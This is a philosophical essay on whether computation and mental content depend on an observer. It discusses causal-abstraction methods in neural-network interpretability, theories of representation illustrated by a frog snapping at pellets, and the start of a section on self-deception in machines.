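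The comparison with cards shows that being relative to a scheme is different from being relative to an observer, since there are fifty-two cards on the table even if nobody counts them. But Curtis-Trudel goes too far in suggesting that a fixed scheme lets us predict what Putnam's rock will do, because anyone who can write down Putnam's scheme already knows what the rock will do.

His defence also does little to help computational functionalists. He takes no position on whether any scheme is privileged by nature, and relies on researchers' purposes to single one out. That is enough for science, as Schweizer argued on similar grounds. But whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on a researcher's purposes, so a functionalist needs something in the person to single out the right scheme.

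### Kirchhoff's doubt that brains compute

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff objects to the claim that the brain literally carries out the computations in scientists' models of it, because he thinks the models provide no evidence for this. He does not object to scientists using computational models to study the brain.

In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, on The Brains Blog, Kirchhoff gives the example of the *Laplacian of a Gaussian*, an operation that vision scientists use to model how the visual system detects edges. It blurs an image and then measures how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. Its exact mathematical form uses a bell curve that extends to infinity, perfect second derivatives and numbers with infinitely many decimal places. No nervous system has any of these. Kirchhoff infers that nervous systems do not compute this operation,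 just as no real population is infinite, although some models in genetics treat populations as if they were. More generally, he argues that no physical system can implement a computation whose formal description is idealised.

Maley worries that on this reasoning nothing computes, since a laptop does not have infinite precision either. Kirchhoff replies that a laptop can approximate the operation as closely as anyone likes, and that he does not deny that some physical systems compute. But a patch of neurons might also compute an approximation. If a finite approximation is enough for a laptop to count as computing, Kirchhoff needs a reason other than the idealisations in the mathematics to exclude the neurons.

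He is right that a model's success does not show that the brain works the way the model does. Kaplan and Craver would agree, since a model can predict what people see without matching anything inside them. To show that neurons compute a finite version of the operation, neuroscientists would have to find cells whose activity corresponds to the steps, then change that activity and see whether the later steps change as the model predicts. If the result were negative, the claim that these neurons carry out the operation would be false, rather than true only for an observer.

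## Whether an algorithm found in a neural network is really there

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron has a numerical value called its *activation*, which depends on a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task, but nobody writes an algorithm for it to follow. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which algorithm it has learned. They can read every weight and activation, and they can pause the network partway through a run and overwrite any part of it. Nobody can record or control every cell in a human brain this way. If researchers still disagree about the network's algorithm, it isn't because they can't observe some of its parts.

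Some ordinary uncertainty remains because nobody can try every possible input. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked the common practice of testing a claim about a language model's components on one batch of prompts. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000. More trials reduce this kind of error, but some disagreements would remain no matter how many trials were run.

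### Swapping states between two inputs

Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by *causal abstraction*, for which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides a general theory. They treat the algorithm and the network alike, as sets of variables in which some determine others, and ask whether changes to one have the same effects as matching changes to the other. The test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm for the task, with at least one intermediate variable.
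2. Map that variable to some of the network's states, such as the activations of three particular neurons.
3. Run the network on one input, the *source*, and record those states. Then run it on another input, the *base*, but overwrite the same states with the recorded ones.
4. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

The swap in step 3 is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose that a network adds three digits. Someone proposes that it first computes S, the sum of the first two digits, then adds the third, and that a certain group of neurons carries S. Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 7, 1, 5. The network normally outputs 6 for the base and 13 for the source. S is 8 for the source, so if the proposal is right, the swap should make the network output 8 + 3 = 11, which is the wrong answer for both inputs. Other outputs would suggest other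 proposals:

| Output after the swap | What the neurons seem to carry |
|---|---|
| 11 | The sum of the first two digits |
| 7 | The sum of the last two digits |
| 12 | The first digit alone |
| 13 | The whole total |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source. Even neurons that had no effect on the output would score 6.7%, because S is the same for the base and the source in that share of the pairs. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means that it does so approximately. However, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that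 the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so somebody has to choose the swaps.

Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map*, which turns a layer's activations into equally many new numbers without losing information. For example, a map might turn the activations 3 and 1 into their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. To change the sum to 10 and keep the difference, a researcher sets the two neurons to 6 and 4. This map is *linear*, because each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Researchers train the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this training procedure with making interchange interventions practical for large language models.

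### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any map is allowed, a network aligns perfectly with *every* algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends, as with strings of text.
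- No two inputs put a layer in the same state, so every layer preserves the information about which input came in.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows how the proof works. Because a layer preserves the whole input, a map can turn its activations into new numbers that each encode the whole input. One of these numbers can stand for S, because decoding it as 7, 1, 5 is enough to work out that S is 8. Swapping that number into the base run creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, because the other numbers still encode 1, 2, 3. The map can translate this combination back into any activations not already in use, and the proof uses activations that lead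 to the output 11. To show that the network adds the last two digits first, the proof would use activations that lead to 7.

The map therefore already contains the answers to the swaps, much as a person who reads primes off a rock has to work out the primes herself. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and say the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The proof also assumes activations have unlimited decimal places, which no computer stores.

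Their experiments show that researchers can nevertheless find maps that are far too permissive. They used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, a variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100% on all four models before training, when their weights were still random.

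The theorem does not predict this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and an untrained model cannot pick out the right name. But the score counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map helps produce the output. The map was itself a neural network that the researchers had trained on a million swaps. It had probably learned much of the task that the language model had not.

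### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can also find too many explanations without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

They began one search with *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways its neurons could be read as logic gates while fitting the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of about 45,500. In the other search, they began with algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry the algorithms' intermediate variables. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including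 some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

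These totals overstate the disagreement, as the examples that Méloux and colleagues list for another XOR network show. One algorithm computes "at least one input is true, and not both". Another computes "it is not the case that both are true or neither is". Both map perfectly onto the same two neurons. One mapping interprets a certain neuron as representing "not both", and the other interprets it as representing "both". The neuron separates the inputs in the same way in both cases, so the two explanations differ only in their labels.

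Two other explanations agree on everything that happens when the network runs normally. A neuron receives signals from two earlier ones, U and V, where U means "not both inputs are true" and V means "neither input is true". On one reading the neuron computes "not U", and on the other it computes "neither U nor V". The two functions differ only when U is false and V is true, which no input can produce. The circuit search did not include interventions, but a researcher could set U and V to those values by hand and see what the neuron does.

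Some of the disagreements are about grouping. The same neuron has three levels of activation. It is lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are false, and highest when both are true. Whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1 changes which gate the neuron computes, as with Shagrir's gates. Other disagreements are about where a variable is stored. The variable "at least one input is true" maps perfectly to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, but overwriting either neuron has the predicted effect, and a fuller description would mention both. It would be a mistake to call either one the only place where the network stores the variable.

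### How close this comes to Putnam's proof

The maps of Sutter and colleagues must give the right result for every input, and also after swaps that put the network in states it would never reach by itself. The usual reply to Putnam, that his rock matches an automaton only on a single run, therefore does not work against them.

Their theorem is closer to Chalmers's result about objects with a dial and a record of their inputs. In the theorem, the layers keep the record, and the outputs are right because the network is assumed to solve the task. An unrestricted alignment map also gets around Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, because each of its new numbers can depend on every neuron in the layer.

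When researchers do require separate neurons, most algorithms fail. For the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas, and only four had a perfect mapping. This test did not identify a single algorithm, but it ruled out the other 52, whereas Putnam's method never rules out any.

### Whether simplicity is a fact about the network

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and Sutter and colleagues report an experiment that supports it. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network to follow the steps of the first formula. Using linear maps on its second layer, the first formula scored perfectly and the second scored about 75%. When they trained a network on the second formula, the second scored perfectly and the first scored about 65%. Linear maps thus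 identified the formula each network had been trained to follow, while non-linear maps gave both formulas nearly perfect scores in both networks. However, the test favoured simple maps because the training had forced each intermediate variable into its own set of neurons.

Networks that learn freely may store information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, do so. A rule that allowed only linear maps could therefore miss an algorithm that a network really follows. In the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This inclines Sutter and colleagues towards linear maps, but they say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

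Whether a map is linear does not depend on anyone's preferences, and linearity matters partly because of how the network works. Each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the activations before it, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded variable in one step. Extracting a variable from a more complicated code would take further layers, and the network may not have layers that do this. Piccinini similarly groups voltages by how the next component responds to them. Researchers therefore have a reason other than convenience to prefer simple maps, but they still have to choose how complicated a map may be.

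Choosing the smallest circuit is harder to defend in this way. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it involves one more neuron than another, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the intact network, the larger and smaller circuits both run every time. A researcher may prefer the smaller one because it is easier to understand, but that does not make it the one that produces the answer.

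### Testing maps on new inputs

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that contained names from the training data. When they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model using new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. With the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps scored fairly high.

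This is good evidence that the trained model has something the random one lacks, and nobody's taste affects the result. But someone had to think of changing the names, and a map that passes one such test may fail another. Even passing every test wouldn't show that the algorithm is unique, since several algorithms might generalise equally well.

Two papers from 2026 focus on the assumptions behind such tests. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state what they must assume before an experiment can support a causal claim. In causal abstraction, for instance, they assume that the match between the network's states and the algorithm's variables holds under intervention. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a certain search procedure identifies a causal abstraction of a system, given a particular assumption. That assumption suits systems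 in which many small components do similar jobs, and whether a particular network satisfies it is a question about the network.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that serves it may be good enough. They compare this with classical mechanics, where Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations give the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the strict definition of causal abstraction cannot express how complete an explanation is, because under it an algorithm either abstracts a network or does not.

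Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they can all be true together. When two of them predict different results for some intervention, at least one is wrong, even if both fit the network's behaviour. He and colleagues built one network with feedback loops and another without them that give identical outputs at a fixed delay. Comparing only inputs with those outputs could not distinguish the two networks, however many trials were run. Recording a single interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

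They also show that a question can have a definite answer once researchers have fixed its terms. They studied *attention heads*, which carry information from one word to another in a language model, and looked for the smallest number they had to swap to change the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. Three models from one family could name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. Across seven models, live interventions confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size was enough, with a controlled risk of error. Once the researchers had chosen the components, the task and the 90% threshold, the number of heads needed depended on the model.

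A claim of this kind can be true of several sets of heads at once, so it does not require a unique circuit. It also concerns whole heads, which anyone can locate without training a map. He and colleagues say their method would work equally well for variables that a trained map picks out, because it uses only the outcomes of the swaps. But for the same reason, it would certify the high scores of the untrained Pythia models, as long as the test sentences contained familiar names.

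## Whether content, and so error, depends on an interpreter

Researchers who find neurons that carry the sum of two digits often say that the neurons *represent* the sum. If so, the neurons can also misrepresent it. A researcher might overwrite them so that they carry 8 while the network's first two digits are 1 and 2. The result would show only what the later layers do with the neurons' state. It is natural to call the state wrong as well, but it can be wrong only if it has a *content*, that is, if it is about something and represents it as being a certain way. So if the content depends on someone's interpretation, the error does too.

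### What a state needs in order to be wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Her brain state has the paper as its *target*, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, and "cat" as its content. She misrepresents the paper because it does not fit that content. If the same brain state had meant "something pale is moving", she would have been right.

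Whether the state is wrong therefore depends partly on whatever fixes its content. It also depends on the paper not being a cat, which an interpreter could not choose even if they could choose what the state meant.

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because if crumpled paper causes the "cat" state, then the state's content is "cat or crumpled paper". Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Any better theory has to exclude some of a state's actual causes from its content and explain why it excludes those causes in particular.

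### Thoughts and road signs

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, in a sense unrelated to intending. A road sign that warns of a bend has *derived* intentionality, because it means "bend" only through the thoughts and conventions of the people who put it up and read it. A driver's belief that the road bends seems to have *original* intentionality, since nobody had to give it a meaning. Some intentionality has to be original, or the derived kind would have no source, much as Searle's interpreters cannot all need interpreters.

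Searle and Fodor hold that machines have only derived content. Dennett challenges them with a story about a woman who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect her capsule. She cannot steer it while she sleeps, so it has to find energy, avoid dangers, bargain with other robots and set its own goals, some of which she would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot's plans are about things only because of her purposes, then our thoughts have only derived content too, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes.

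That does not quite follow, because the woman had thoughts from which the robot's states could derive their meaning, while genes, as Dennett himself insists, have none. Intentionality is usually defined as original if it does not derive from other intentionality, so content fixed by natural selection would be original. Dennett's comparison is more effective against the idea that we have special authority over what our own thoughts mean. If their meaning depends on what our ancestors' brains were selected for, we cannot discover it by introspection alone.

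### A frog and a black pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark things that move past it, which are usually flies. If an experimenter tosses a black lead pellet, the frog will catch and swallow that too, and a frog with a damaged thalamus may even try to catch the experimenter's hand. Whether the frog is wrong depends on the content of the state that triggers the tongue.

| Content of the state | Edible beetle | Black pellet | Experimenter's hand |
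|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frog food | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Whatever triggers the tongue | Right | Right | Right |

Dennett, Egan and the naturalists Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske can agree about everything that happens between the frog's eye and its stomach, but they disagree about which row is correct and whether anything besides an interpreter makes it so.

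### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett holds that something has beliefs if people can usefully predict its behaviour from the *intentional stance*. This means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. We can instead take the *design stance*, as when we expect a smoke alarm to sound because that is what it is for, or the *physical stance*, where we would calculate what its parts will do. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his remark that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, since the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them.

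Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds to the worry that this makes beliefs depend on who is looking. He argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be without calculating the state of each cell.

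The description "it is catching food" likewise covers thousands of snaps, each of which would take a long calculation from the physical stance. By this description, the frog errs when it takes the pellet. Dennett thinks it is less clear where the error lies. The error is in the signal from the eye if that signal means "fly", but if it means "dark moving patch", the signal is correct and the mistake occurs later.

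Dennett thinks that if we weakened the interpretation further, until the frog never made a mistake, we would miss what the mechanism is for. Many animals have visual cells that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Hardly anything in nature looks like that except another animal facing the viewer, so the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that the signal amounts to "someone is looking at you". "Symmetrical pattern on the retina" is a safer reading, but it leaves out why animals have such cells.

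Two readings of the frog's states may fit its behaviour and design equally well. The blog New Savanna (2018) quotes a summary of Dennett's view that compares beliefs to centres of gravity and denies that any deeper fact could settle such a tie. A bus's centre of gravity is not a physical part of the bus, but its position affects how far the bus can lean before it falls over, whatever anyone thinks. So on Dennett's account, the frog's behaviour and design mostly determine what its states mean, and nothing settles the ties that remain.

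Critics ask who interprets the interpreter, which is the regress that Searle described. Dennett's definition avoids it because it requires only that an interpretation *would* work, whether or not anyone makes one, just as a glider in the Game of Life exists even if nobody watches it.

He has more trouble saying how well an interpretation must work. In *Real Patterns* he allows that two people may see different patterns in the same data, each dismissing some of it as noise, and that both may predict successfully. If we say a frog hunts food, the pellet is an exception. Saying that it hunts small, dark, moving things removes the exception but doesn't explain why a frog in a pond full of pellets would starve. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how real Dennett's patterns are meant to be, and here too proposes a test of simplicity, based on whether a short program could translate the system's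 physical states into the pattern. Someone still has to choose how short the program must be, as with mappings for rocks.

### Content as the theorist's gloss

Egan gives the theorist a much larger role. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which she summarises in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, separates a computational theory from the *gloss* that scientists put on it. The theory describes structures in the brain, the mathematical function they compute and how they compute it. It also records facts about the creature's normal surroundings, such as which structure becomes active when an edge is in view. The claim that the structure *represents* an edge belongs to the gloss, which helps connect the theory with the ability scientists wanted to explain. For Egan, states have meanings, and can be accurate or inaccurate, only relative to a gloss.

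According to *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026), Egan does consider mathematical content essential to a computational description, because it specifies what the system does. Cells that compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian would still compute it if their input came from the ears. But she does not think the cells are literally about numbers. She compares computational models with measurement, in which a stone's mass can correspond to the number seven on a scale of grams although the stone has no meaningful relation to seven. On her view, "these cells represent vectors" is a convenient way of saying that the system's causal organisation matches the mathematical function.

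A reader of the summary asked how theorists can tell which correlations matter without already interpreting the creature's internal states. Egan replied that the theorist may choose among the contents, and used the frog as an example. "Fly" suits someone studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" suits someone asking how snapping helps it survive, and "small, dark, moving thing" suits someone studying how the prey-catching mechanism works. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore made an error if the theorist chooses "fly", but not if the theorist chooses "small, dark, moving thing".

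*Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* argues that anyone who keeps content only as a gloss agrees with the eliminativist that content is not real. This does not follow, because a claim about content can be true relative to an interpreter's purposes, just as the claim that a note is legal tender is true relative to a country's laws. But if content is only a gloss, frogs make mistakes only relative to such purposes.

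The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that content helps explain behaviour and is not a mere gloss, because correct representation explains why creatures succeed and misrepresentation explains why they fail. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that the correlations between a creature's internal states and its surroundings are enough to explain both. A frog usually gets fed because its internal state usually occurs when food is within reach. It goes hungry among pellets because they set off the same state but do not nourish it. On this view, that explanation is complete, and the word "misrepresents" only abbreviates it.

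Shea thinks that this concedes everything he wants except the label. Egan disagrees, because Shea also claims that one of the correlations is the right one. He chooses the correlation with nutritious flying objects, arguing that a correlation with food directly explains how the mechanism came to feed frogs. A correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that such things are usually food. Egan objects that the first explanation is simpler for us, but that the frog relies on both correlations equally. Her objection is convincing if the theorist decides what the mechanism is supposed to achieve. Shea would say that evolutionary history already determines this, because frogs with the mechanism spread by getting nutrients. But they also spread by catching small dark things, which is how they got the nutrients, so it is hard to see how evolution alone could support his choice.

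In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies dispute the distinction between theory and gloss. Computational structures are not neatly marked out in the brain, so neuroscientists look for activity that goes with something in the experiment, such as a cue. They provisionally treat the activity as representing the cue, then revise their view of the activity and its content together. For instance, they may decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters as well as their number. Mace and Roskies argue that if content guides the search for these structures, it belongs to the theory.

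They describe the research accurately, but researchers may need a false theory to find something real. They also allow that a finished theory might describe the brain without mentioning content. Their argument would be decisive only if nothing except content could determine which brain activity counts as the same structure, but interventions on the next cell could often do so.

Orlandi questions the inference that because a state could have several contents, it really has none. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's cells represent, but some answers are still plainly wrong, and which ones are wrong depends on how the mechanism works and where the toad lives. This seems right. It would be wrong to say the cells represent a thunderstorm, even if some theorist found that description useful.

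Egan also faces the question of who interprets the interpreter, and Dennett's answer helps her less. She extends her account to everyday beliefs and desires, so a theorist's purposes have content only relative to a further gloss. She could reply that the theorist's brain, like the frog's, operates causally without needing content. That avoids a regress, but nothing then determines which purpose the theorist really has.

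In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao said that neuroscientists should be free to call brain activity a "representation" even if it has little to do with mental representation. She objects only when they switch from one sense of the word to the other and act as if they had explained something.

### Content fixed by history

Millikan and Dretske try to explain content without relying on anyone's purposes. They appeal to a state's function, meaning what it was selected or recruited to do through natural selection or learning.

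To find a state's content, Millikan asks about its *consumers*, the systems that use it. For the frog, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The prey-catching system uses the state to direct the tongue.
2. Such systems spread among frogs because they fed them.
3. They fed them only on the occasions when there was food where the frog snapped.
4. So the content is "frog food there".

The frog is wrong about the pellet because of its ancestors' history. Most of the ancestors' snaps could have missed, as long as enough of them caught something edible. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when circumstances make the response to it appropriate for the monkeys' survival, so the three calls mean leopard, eagle and snake.

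Dretske begins with the producer of the state. One thing *indicates* another if, under local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but not where squirrels also ring doorbells. Indication therefore cannot be mistaken, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to indicate it. Stich explains how an animal's state can get such a function by conditioning. The state comes to cause a movement *because* it indicates something, and from then on its function is to indicate that thing.

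Dretske saw a difficulty in some ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards water with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They seem to have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature has determinate contents only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing. Under this proposal, a frog whose snapping was entirely innate would not be definitely wrong about the pellet. He later gave up learning as a condition for having content at all, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

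Fodor raised the same worry about frogs. If the small dark things in a frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, which is how it could favour the heart's pumping over the sound it makes.

This reply works for hearts but only partly for frogs, because two properties of the fly played a causal role. The fly was small, dark and moving, which set off the frog's visual system, and it was nutritious, which kept the frog alive. Karen Neander bases content on the first. She argues that selection cannot have favoured a visual system for responding to nutrients, because no frog's visual system ever responded to them. On her account, the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog is right about the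 pellet, though a damaged frog is wrong about the hand.

Millikan and Neander could agree about every event in the history of frogs. The visual system was selected for responding to how things look, and the prey-catching system for getting food. Perhaps the state has a content for each, in which case the frog is right on one and wrong on the other. Egan would say that only a theorist's purpose could pick one of them as *the* content, but it is not obvious that there has to be just one. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that accepting indeterminate content in such simple cases might mean accepting it for many unconscious states of the human brain too. That indeterminacy would be awkward for cognitive science, but it would not make those states depend on an observer.

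### A creature without a history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of a living frog. The philosopher Donald Davidson told this story about a copy of himself, Swampman. On Millikan's theory, the copied frog's states have no content because its mechanisms were never selected for anything. So although it would snap at the pellet just as the original does, it would not be making an error.

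Many people find this hard to believe, especially about Swampman, who would talk exactly as Davidson did. Dretske tries to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it is not failing at anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Others compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, even if it seemed natural to call it that. Similarly, a state that merely resembles a belief may not be one.

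These replies are easier to accept for gauges than for people. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a state with content. Shea's theory makes the result less extreme, because it lets functions come from learning and from whatever helps an individual stay alive. As Egan notes with approval, Swampman's states could then begin to acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings. The swamp frog would have to feed for a while before it could be wrong about a pellet. Its error would then depend on its past, which is strange, but it still wouldn't depend on an observer.

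### What changes when we relabel the state

We can now ask what would remain of any supposed error if we merely redescribed the state. Suppose we say that the frog's state means "small dark thing there" instead of "food there". The frog is then right about the pellet rather than wrong, but it still has lead in its stomach and has missed a meal.

A road sign, by contrast, is no better or worse off whatever its symbol means. If someone has turned a sign warning of a bend to face a straight road, we could remove the error by taking its symbol to mean "straight road". If the old meaning leads drivers to brake for a bend that is not there, the error affects the drivers, as we should expect if the sign's meaning comes from them.

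A failure can be independent of how we label an animal's states without being a misrepresentation. A frog with an injured tongue, for example, misses meals without being wrong about anything. To show that an internal state causes the failure, an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by triggering the state when nothing edible is near and seeing whether the frog snaps. If it does, the frog fails because a state that normally leads it to food has occurred without any food. This is true whatever we call the state. Millikan would call the failure misrepresentation, while Egan would accept the facts but treat that description as a gloss.

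Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows that what we say a brain state means may matter little to the creature that has it. The kimu are imaginary animals that are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and could not recognise one. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, these kimu will run towards it and be eaten, whether they are making a mistake, as Millikan's theory implies, or seeing correctly, as Pietroski thinks.

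Other errors, if they are errors, would not affect how well a creature does. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing has the colours we see. All our experiences of colour would then be wrong, but always in the same way, so we would still pick ripe fruit as successfully as before. If we took an experience of red to mean only that a surface reflects light in a certain way, the error would disappear, and nobody would be better or worse off. One could conclude that such an error exists only in the interpretation. Mendelovici concludes instead that these errors are a problem for theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, which have difficulty allowing for them.

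## When a machine can be said to deceive itself

A frog that swallows a lead pellet may be wrong about it, but nobody would say that the frog has deceived itself. It is more tempting to say this of a machine that gives a false account of its own workings. But self-deception requires a good deal more than being wrong, as these terms show, from the least demanding to the most:

- A *faulty signal* no longer depends on what it normally depends on, like the needle of a fuel gauge that has stuck. It can be faulty in this sense without meaning anything.
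- *Misrepresentation* adds a content that does not fit the facts.
- A *false self-report* adds a topic and an audience. The machine sends out a signal about its own state, and the signal misrepresents that state.
- *Deception of others* adds an aim. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief and knows or believes that it is false. The belief can be about anything.
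- *Self-deception* makes the deceiver and the victim the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description: because of some motive or emotion, a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

The "self" in "self-deception" is the one who is deceived, and the false belief need not be about oneself. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of her evidence suggests otherwise. Someone can also be mistaken about themselves without having a motive for the mistake. So a false self-report is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-deception.

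### The paradoxes of self-deception

If self-deception works like lying to another person, it seems impossible for two reasons. A liar believes a statement is false and the victim believes it is true, so a self-deceiver would have to believe both at once, in full awareness. Philosophers call this the *static paradox*. The *dynamic paradox* is about how anyone could get into such a state. A self-deceiver would have to know about the plan to deceive in order to carry it out, but could then hardly fall for it.

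*Intentionalists* hold that self-deception is intentional, and they avoid the paradoxes by dividing the mind. Some divide it over time. For example, an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and plants false ones, expecting to forget doing so. A year later she reads the false records and believes that she is innocent. Others divide the mind at a single time. Davidson requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes, while the philosopher Amélie Rorty describes a deceiving part with its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

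Dividing the mind over time does not explain many ordinary cases of self-deception. A philosopher may read an accurate list of her article's faults in a rejection letter and, while reading it, still think the article is excellent. Inner agents can explain this, but they raise other puzzles, and even intentionalists agree that nobody should invent them just to explain self-deception.

The philosopher Alfred Mele drops the intention. On his *deflationary* account, Allison never plans to deceive herself and need never have believed that her daughter has difficulties. Her wish that all is well biases how she handles the evidence. Mele offers six conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

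1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the evidence in a way that some motive has biased.
3. This bias causes the belief in a normal way, and not by some freak chain of events.
4. The person's evidence supports the opposite belief better.
5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. The belief comes from reflective, critical reasoning, which the person wrongly thinks is properly directed.

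The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that we strongly wish for many things without coming to believe them, and that an intention would explain why a wish biases us only sometimes. Mele replies that bias depends on which mistake would be worse for the person. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would rather believe falsely that no exploited farmers produced it than believe falsely that they did. He may therefore require much stronger evidence before he accepts the bad news. This explains some of the selectivity without assuming such an intention, and we can look for a similar difference in evidence standards in a machine.

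### A robot that runs flat

A robot carries parcels around a warehouse. A sensor measures the voltage of its battery, and a register, which is a memory cell that holds 1 or 0, stores the result. The engineer has marked 1 "charged" and 0 "empty". Before each job, the planner reads the register and sends the robot for another parcel if the register holds 1, or to the charging dock if it holds 0. The engineer built the robot so that a low voltage sets the register to 0.

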